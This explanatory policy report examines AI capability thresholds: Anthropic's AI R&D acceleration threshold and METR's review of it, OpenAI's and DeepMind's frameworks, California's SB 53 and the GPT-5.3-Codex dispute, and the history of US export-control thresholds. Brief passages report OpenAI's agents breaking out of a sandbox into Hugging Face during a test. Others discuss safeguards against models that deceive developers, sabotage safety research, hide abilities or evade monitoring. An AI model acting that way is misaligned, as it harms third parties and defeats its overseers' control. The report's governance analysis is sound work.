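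Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years' progress in one but left out the multiplication. In July 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold again, to settle a case that its staff had been debating. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, and then other sources of progress weaken. Without AI's help growth would fall to threefold, but AI research tools keep it at ninefold. Since 3² is 9, AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because observed progress has not sped up. Progress must be double both the rate expected without AI's contribution and the fastest sustained rate of the past, which in this example means 81-fold growth in a year.

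That choice fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the work of improving AI without triggering this part of the definition. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to its contents pages, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 opens with a list of policy changes that includes both rewritten thresholds, so a reader comparing it with the previous report must account for the changed thresholds.

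In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. However, it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

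After about 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the same newsletter, quotes these figures and a comment from METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. A threshold of twice the old rate falls inside the interval, so METR's estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

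Readers cannot check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing with the US financial regulator, which bases the decision on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document dated the day before had concluded that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the policy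 counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

Anthropic's announcement partly supports Karnofsky's prediction, since the company declared that the threshold had been crossed when it could have kept disputing this. But the announcement came five days after METR published its findings, so outside scrutiny may have mattered as much as the lighter consequences. Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security for a model that met its version of this threshold. Under the July policy, crossing the threshold triggers a mandatory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report and the promises to delay in certain competitive situations.

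### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. For each one, the company also sets a lower alert threshold on its tests, to gain time before a model reaches the critical level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. When test results are ambiguous, an alert threshold lets a company respond without declaring whether a model has reached the critical level. The company still has to judge how large the gap between the two thresholds should be, and Anthropic gave up trying to set that gap with a number in 2024.

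Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion about competitors in February 2025, a year before Anthropic did. It described security as a collective action problem, in which one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not take them.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those rated high or lower. The April 2025 revision kept two levels and redefined them, with "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. High models needed sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also needed them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the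 framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause resembles Anthropic's footnote but appears in the main text.

OpenAI has also assigned ratings as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. As Anthropic did with ASL-3, OpenAI applied stricter safeguards without establishing that either model had reached the threshold.

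On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began a limited release, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Even the highest rating in the framework led to restrictions rather than a halt. Only weeks before giving Astra that rating, OpenAI had announced that it would rewrite the framework, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

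## How a developer's own threshold becomes legally binding

Before 2026, a company that ignored a threshold in its own safety policy risked mainly its reputation. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, large developers also risk a penalty. The law uses compute and revenue to decide which companies it covers, and it requires the large ones to write and follow their own capability thresholds, though it sets none itself. Williams and Freund describe the companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for this law and for its counterparts in New York and the EU.

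### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. AGORA's copy of the statute lists ten topics for the framework to cover. One is how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. The legislature left the content to the developer and set no minimum standard.

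The duty to comply makes that content legally binding. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having a particular monitoring system in place before it releases any model able to break into a protected corporate network. If it releases such a model without the system, it violates SB 53. A competitor whose framework has no monitoring requirement can release an equally capable model without the system and comply.

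The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the statute doesn't define a material change or an adequate justification. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore raise the threshold first and justify the change afterward.

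With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow its framework. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

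Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, but the statute doesn't explain how to count violations. For the smallest company in this group, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

The attorney general may have to rely on insiders to learn of a breach, because developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the act. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so this protection covers a tester who reports that managers ignored a threshold.

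### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose the same kind of framework duty, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. Without an audit, outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's summary of how it followed its framework. An auditor with access to internal test results could check that summary, but would have little to check it against if the framework were vague.

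In Europe, developers' own thresholds enter the law through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies sign it voluntarily and can rely on it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories define *risk tiers*, levels of capability or risk that they use to decide whether a model is acceptable. METR's example framework (2025), based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, includes sections on deciding whether to accept a risk and estimating when models will reach higher tiers.

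California can penalise a company for departing from its framework but has no clear power to object that the framework is too weak. In the EU, the tiers are a way to meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can ask whether they are good enough to do that.

One document can serve both systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's SB 53 framework and also the public summary of the fuller document it keeps under the EU Code. For most kinds of risk it defines three tiers, and the upper two show how much their precision varies:

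| Risk | Second tier | Third tier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks that stop small groups from scaling up attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | In use |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle without human help | In use |
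| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion | Exploratory, except for AI self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None defined | Exploratory |

OpenAI calls the cyber tiers measurable, but the document gives no test scores for the boundaries between them. The document refers to performance levels set in advance and leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The weapons tier also depends on a baseline, which SB 53 lets each company pick for itself. OpenAI compares its models with tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's 2025 policy used online resources available in 2023.

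### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release had broken the law, which OpenAI denies. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the act.

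The allegation concerned OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks as a precaution, after it passed all three of the company's cyber tests. According to the Midas Project, the High rating required safeguards in case the model itself deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

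OpenAI had addressed the point on the day of release. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, notes that the policy's wording "is ambiguous". Readers could take it to require these safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI had meant to require them only when that rating came "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. In the same passage, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for it and relied on stand-ins such as the benchmark TerminalBench.

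Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, in the newsletter thezvi, agreed and added that OpenAI had fallen short even on its own reading, because if it could not rule out long-range autonomy, it should have treated the model as having it, as it had for cyberattacks. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

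OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. Its policy also gives it an argument. In April 2025 OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy as a research category, an area that did not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking, so its practice of assuming the worst about uncertain cases did not clearly extend to autonomy. But on this reading, a legally binding safeguard depended on a threshold that nobody had defined or knew how to test.

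OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against its developers. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, would not be an adequate safeguard for internal use on its own.

OpenAI's duties under SB 53 also depend on whether its note clarified its framework or changed it. A clarification would create no new duty. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification by 7 March, and the Midas Project could then argue that the old wording still governed a model already in use inside the company. If that distinction holds, a company has an incentive to describe any late change as a clarification.

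The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action or court ruling appears to have become public since, so nobody knows whether a company's account of what it meant can override what its published text seems to require.

### Reasons to promise less

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking the promises in their frameworks, so a company takes the least legal risk by promising little. If its framework said that stricter safeguards apply when a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts at a named task, anyone with the test log could show a breach. If the framework said instead that they apply when a model provides "meaningful" help, the company could defend almost any decision. OpenAI's defence in February relied on the ambiguity of its own wording, and other companies' lawyers could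 decide to keep their wording ambiguous for the same reason.

thezvi, who thinks OpenAI did break the law, makes a related complaint. In his view, SB 53 punishes OpenAI for "having a good initial set of commitments" and for being honest about not having met them. A developer with a weaker framework, or one that kept quiet about the gap, would have been harder to accuse.

A company can also keep its legal commitments separate from its more ambitious ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later it removed the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy. If that commitment had been in the compliance framework, the state could have enforced it until Anthropic changed the text, and Anthropic would have had to justify the change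 publicly within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons anyway, so the main effect of keeping the commitment voluntary was that the state could not enforce it before Anthropic removed it.

The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy left out, so the split is not simply a way to promise less. Companies also have an ordinary reason to keep a stable document for regulators and a separate one they can revise as their research changes.

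OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. It still uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements, and it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". The newer document describes safeguards in general terms, without assigning them to particular tiers, and says that the company "may" consult outside experts. An allegation like the Midas Project's would be harder to make against that text. OpenAI presented the document as an explanation of how its practices fit the new laws and did not connect it with the dispute.

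Both companies' voluntary policies may still be subject to SB 53. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and both policies fit that description. It also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore face a penalty, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A court might not accept these readings of the law.

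KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. SB 53 explains at most a small part of these changes, because OpenAI loosened its policy five months before the governor signed the law and Anthropic gave other reasons for its change.

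### Whether quiet revision is now harder

When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic argued that under SB 53, safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies. The GPT-5.3-Codex case partly supports this. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published policy with OpenAI's published account of the model and report the difference to a public official. It could have made the same comparison in 2025, but the policy would not have had similar legal force. A company can still weaken its framework, but it now has to publish the weaker version and give a reason, which outsiders can check against its earlier reasons and its competitors' policies.

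There is less evidence that the law deters breaches. thezvi wrote that he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid a fine of a few million dollars. He sees more value in being able to tell the public that a company appears to have broken the law, which is easier to understand than a dispute over a safety policy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 requires very little because companies choose their own plans and can change them. He called the alleged breach especially embarrassing for that reason.

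Some failures may not be covered by the law. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The law requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. KQED considers OpenAI's test exempt, although its purpose was to measure hacking ability. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

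A month later OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. These duties would partly overlap with the safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If legislators added them to the statute, the duties would apply however a company had worded its own thresholds.

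## What happened to computer and chip thresholds in export control

No AI law has replaced its compute threshold, so evidence about how long such a correction takes must come from other fields. US export control provides two completed cases. From the early 1990s, officials controlled computers by their theoretical speed, and they changed the measure in 2006. From October 2022, they controlled AI chips partly by the speed of their connections, and they dropped that criterion a year later.

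### Computers rated by theoretical speed

The US government requires a licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help design nuclear warheads. In the 1990s it rated computers by *composite theoretical performance*, an estimate of speed calculated from the design and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress). It raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

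In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and about 50 others made up tier 3, where military buyers needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000.

The administration relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that export controls were no longer effective for computers below about 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. Officials also could not explain or document why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. Computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

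| Announced | Licence needed for tier 3 above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together had raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, mostly in the last two years.

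### Ordinary machines above the line

Intel's 386 processor, which powered personal computers in the late 1980s, rated about 6 MTOPS. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor rated between 3,000 and 4,000, and manufacturers expected to sell one rated at 6,100 that autumn. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

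Officials set new levels based on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be common within months, so they chose 28,000. This kept ordinary products free of the controls but didn't identify which machines could help a weapons programme. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them between 20,000 and 28,000. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the President's report justifying the increase covered only 22 of the 172.

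After years of trailing the market, the threshold moved ahead of it in 2002 because the administration relied on a wrong forecast. It justified 190,000 MTOPS by saying that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors early that year. When GAO asked the companies in May, only Unisys was making one. The industry had supplied the forecast, and Commerce had not done a formal study to check it.

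### The waiting period

After the 1996 relaxation, exporters shipped computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress, worried about proliferation, wrote its own threshold into section 1211 of the defence authorisation act of November 1997, which is reproduced in *Title 50* of the United States Code. Anyone selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify Commerce first, and needed a licence if Commerce or another consulted agency objected within ten days.

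The President could raise the 2,000 figure after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such computers, every military use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The waiting period before the new level took effect was originally 180 days, as a statement in *Senate Hearing 106-596* confirms, and Congress cut it to 60 in October 2000.

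The administration predicted that the notifications would cause a "bureaucratic logjam". *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that favours strict controls, cited official testimony that exporters were selling only about two such computers a week. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing later cited GAO's finding that the government had demanded a licence application after more than 10 per cent of notifications. Notification was a light duty, and it apparently produced useful information even though the threshold that triggered it was crude.

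The waiting period did cause some delay. In August 2000 the licensing threshold rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification threshold stayed at 12,500 until the following February. In between, someone exporting a 20,000 MTOPS machine to China needed no licence but still had to notify. Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002) attributes the delay to Congress's waiting period. By February, President Clinton had already announced the next increase, to 85,000.

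Clinton said as he left office that he would prefer to end the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard. He kept them because the 1997 act required it, but he recommended repeal. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal amendment by 217 votes to 207.

### What GAO found wrong with the measure

Officials and industry representatives told GAO in 2000 that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence. The rating depended heavily, perhaps entirely, on a processor's clock rate. It left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory and how the parts of a machine were connected. In December 1997, a group of government, industry and academic experts had found that computers' delivered performance differed from their MTOPS ratings by a factor of two, and expected the gap to widen.

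Anyone could link ordinary computers, each well below the limit of 28,000 MTOPS at the time, into a cluster that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Better ratings of single machines could not fix this problem. India, a tier 3 country, already had such clusters. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were easier to build than to run, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they did not match a purpose-built machine. The State Department, however, thought that clusters made effective control impossible.

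Commerce's technical advisers considered three replacements for MTOPS. Counting processors would have been simple, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. Electrical power per unit of speed was a poor guide to performance. A standard benchmark would have measured real work, but the score changed with the operating system, and some in the industry warned that companies would design computers to get around any benchmark the government picked. GAO noted that none of the three addressed clusters.

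### Adjusted peak performance

The Defense and Energy Departments reviewed MTOPS in 2004. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), they wanted to separate specialised machines with military value from clusters of cheap processors. They were most concerned about vector computers, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers. MTOPS counted the short, low-precision arithmetic that ordinary chips use for video and sound, which could double their apparent performance in scientific computing.

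The new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for non-vector processors. The bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). A machine built from vector processors reaches it at a peak rate of about 0.83 teraflops, and one built from non-vector processors reaches it at 2.5.

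The United States proposed the new level in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, and the group agreed to it that December. The President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April. The bureau expected about 90 per cent fewer licence applications for high performance computers, which amounted to only six in the next half-year. Hardly anyone needed a licence under the better measure by the time the government had it.

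The bureau had converted several old thresholds to the new units. For a minor threshold, it found a chip with the same MTOPS rating, calculated that chip's adjusted peak performance and rounded up. A control at 6 MTOPS, the speed of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops, and the bureau gave no reason in the rule why that level still mattered. MTOPS remained in the entries for microprocessors.

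The bureau also found an outdated figure of 500 MTOPS in a rule about notifying Congress of sales to countries that sponsor terrorism. The rule exempted computers below that speed, but none of them had needed a national security licence since 1998, so the exemption had no effect. Officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure when they raised the main threshold. *Title 50* still contained the original 2,000 MTOPS figure in a copy dated September 2024, although the President's power to set another level had made it obsolete long before.

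GAO's review, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), found that the report to Congress had not fully addressed the three required matters. GAO had made similar criticisms in 2000 and 2002. The new thresholds took effect each time, so the duty to justify them produced reports to Congress but did not improve the evidence.

### The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023

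On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that met two conditions, the first of which was a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It includes low-precision arithmetic, which the bureau had excluded in 2006 because it inflated scientific performance, but which makes up most of the computation in training AI models.

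The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so a slow connection holds back the whole group. GAO had criticised MTOPS for ignoring connections between processors, which the 2022 rule took into account. But because a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by bringing either figure below its threshold.

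Nvidia reduced the connection speed. In November 2022 it released the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the connection speed cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Chinese companies could buy both chips without a licence. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

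The bureau issued a new rule on 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later. It removed the connection speed criterion and made a score of 4,800 a trigger on its own, calling the measure *total processing performance*. It also added *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below 4,800. Chips above 1,600 needed a licence for China if they were dense enough, and a lower tier of the rule covered less dense ones.

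| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Connection (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Not covered |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the second rule. The rule's lower tier began at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of the first threshold on score and the second on density. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the cut-off, she would control it the next day. In April 2025, about a year after H20 sales began, the government told Nvidia that the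 chip needed an export licence. Three months later it said that it would grant the licences.

### Ten years against one

McLoughlin and Fergusson read the Stanford study of November 1995 as already concluding that MTOPS had become a poor measure for export control. Regulators replaced MTOPS more than ten years after that study and a little over five years after GAO's report of December 2000. The connection-speed criterion lasted about a year, from the first rule to the second, which came 11 months after the A800 appeared.

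Congress's role probably does not explain the difference between the computer threshold and the chip rule. The bureau could change the chip rule alone, while changing the computer threshold required a report to Congress and a waiting period. But the wait was never longer than 180 days, and the 1997 act let the President choose the new level. The statute named the old measure, and McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the new formula might need congressional approval, but the administration adopted it after an ordinary report.

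Finding a better formula took much longer. Every alternative proposed since 1999 was either hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data. Raising the number also relieved much of the pressure on exporters, which may have made replacing the measure seem less urgent. Once the Defense and Energy Departments began their review in 2004, the change took about two years, including negotiations with other Wassenaar members.

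The chip threshold was easier to correct. Anyone could see the failure by comparing two Nvidia specification sheets, and the bureau mostly had to delete a condition and keep a performance figure it already used. It did not wait for the Wassenaar states to agree. The year it took to close this obvious gap is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agency could replace a measure that had stopped working altogether.

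### What carries over to AI models

An export threshold for one computer missed what several could do when clustered, much as a compute threshold for one training run can miss a distilled model. Raising or lowering the number fixes neither problem. Legislators who write a compute threshold need to say how it treats combinations, so the counting rules that Erben and colleagues proposed matter as much as the choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

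Companies will also design products to fall just below a threshold when they lose little by doing so. Nvidia could slow a chip's connections and still sell it, because buyers could work around much of the loss. Developers usually lose more by cutting training compute, so compute thresholds should be harder to avoid than the 2022 chip rule.

The 500 MTOPS figure shows the risk of copying thresholds from one law to another. If the EU or California changes its threshold, officials will have to find every contract, guideline and other statute that repeats the old one.

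Wide availability was a good reason to raise the computer thresholds, because an American licence requirement achieves little if many countries can buy a similar computer from someone else. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a duty to assess an AI model's risks, because a dangerous model doesn't become safer when many companies can build one.

Hardware speed is also much easier to measure than model risk. An engineer can calculate adjusted peak performance from a specification sheet, and the government had a list of military programs and the speeds of the computers that ran them. Even so, GAO found that nobody had established which countries could make use of those computers. AI regulators have no comparable list, so they are further from knowing where a threshold should go.

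Most AI regulators cannot correct their rules as quickly as the bureau did. The bureau can issue export rules without the usual public comment period because they concern military and foreign affairs. This speeds up corrections but gives outsiders less chance to spot mistakes beforehand. California's 10^26 threshold is harder to change than the 2,000 MTOPS threshold in the 1997 act was. The President could replace the 1997 figure by sending Congress a report, but only the legislature can amend SB 53.

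## Who gains and who loses when an AI threshold is revised

The legal power to change a threshold has no effect unless the people who hold it want to use it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and its own researchers have advised raising it, but the Commission has not done so. Any revision shifts burdens from some groups to others, and those groups differ in how well organised they are, how much they have already spent on the existing rule, and whether they know that it affects them.

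### Which errors find a lobby

A developer whose harmless model is above the threshold can count the hours its staff spend on reports, a cost the Center for Data Innovation calls a "compliance tax", and it can hire a lobbyist. A dangerous model below the threshold creates no comparable group, because the people it might harm don't know they are at risk and its developer has no reason to draw attention to it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few parties with a lot at stake organise more easily than many parties with a little at stake each.

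Companies may push legislators to correct false positives, while hardly anyone pushes them to correct false negatives until something goes badly wrong. If so, AI thresholds should rise more easily than they fall. US computer export controls fit this prediction. Officials raised the licensing threshold nearly a thousandfold, relying partly on manufacturers' forecasts. But this is only one case, and ordinary computers were getting faster, which could also explain the increase.

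Officials have a reason to avoid raising thresholds. Milton and Rose Friedman's *Free to Choose* (1980) describes a similar incentive in drug approval. The public hears about the official who approves a drug that kills people, but rarely about the official who delays a drug that would have saved lives. An AI regulator who raises a threshold faces a similar risk, because a newly exempt model might later help with an attack, whereas unnecessary reports rarely make the news. Without strong outside pressure, such a regulator would probably leave a low threshold in place.

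Companies that have already complied may also want to keep a rule they once opposed. Suppose a developer spent $20 million building a testing team and a reporting system for a compute threshold, and now spends $5 million a year running them. Raising the threshold above its models would save the $5 million a year but not recover the $20 million. Replacing compute with a capability test might save nothing and require another $20 million. The company could reasonably prefer to keep an outdated compute threshold even if the capability test were a better measure.

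A company's size also affects how much it gains or loses. A cost of $5 million a year is 0.025 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 2.5 per cent for one that earns $200 million. Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that increases its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. A large developer might therefore oppose a higher threshold that exempted its smaller rivals but still covered its own models.

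Auditors and compliance lawyers would lose clients if a threshold rose, so they have a reason to defend a low one. This group has hardly formed in the United States, because the first state audit requirement, in Illinois, begins in 2028.

The last obstacle is a lack of legislative time. A threshold that is slowly becoming less accurate is seldom a legislature's most urgent concern, and many AI bills are already waiting. The FRONTIER Act has been before the House since July 2026, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill. A technical correction would probably have to be part of one of these larger bills.

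These motives are inferences from the economics of regulation. Nobody appears to have measured them among AI companies or their regulators, and the disputes below can only show whether events fit them.

### Pressure to raise the European threshold

The lobbying over the EU's threshold became public just before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Olson's argument predicts this reported motive.

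Raising a threshold would most help companies whose best models fall between the old number and the new one. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a developer whose largest run took 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer face the presumption of systemic risk. A developer at 3 × 10^26 would escape it only for its older models, and would still carry a burden that its smaller competitor had lost. Few European companies have trained models on the scale of the leading American ones, so a higher threshold would help European companies more.

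The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years about catastrophic risks from AI, was among the experts who also supported an update. They wanted it to include a rebuttal mechanism, although the Act already lets a developer contest the presumption. Judging from what each side asked for, these experts may have had different reasons from the French and German governments. A higher threshold is enough for a government that wants relief for its companies, but someone worried about risk would care more about whether regulators can correct mistakes about individual models.

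The Commission planned to brief the member states at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold change to its broader simplification of EU digital rules. It had a practical reason to keep them separate, because it can change the threshold by itself, while the simplification needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

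By April 2026 the plan had not led to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to the same report. When the Commission's powers to enforce the rules began in August 2026, the threshold was still the number that negotiators had chosen in 2023.

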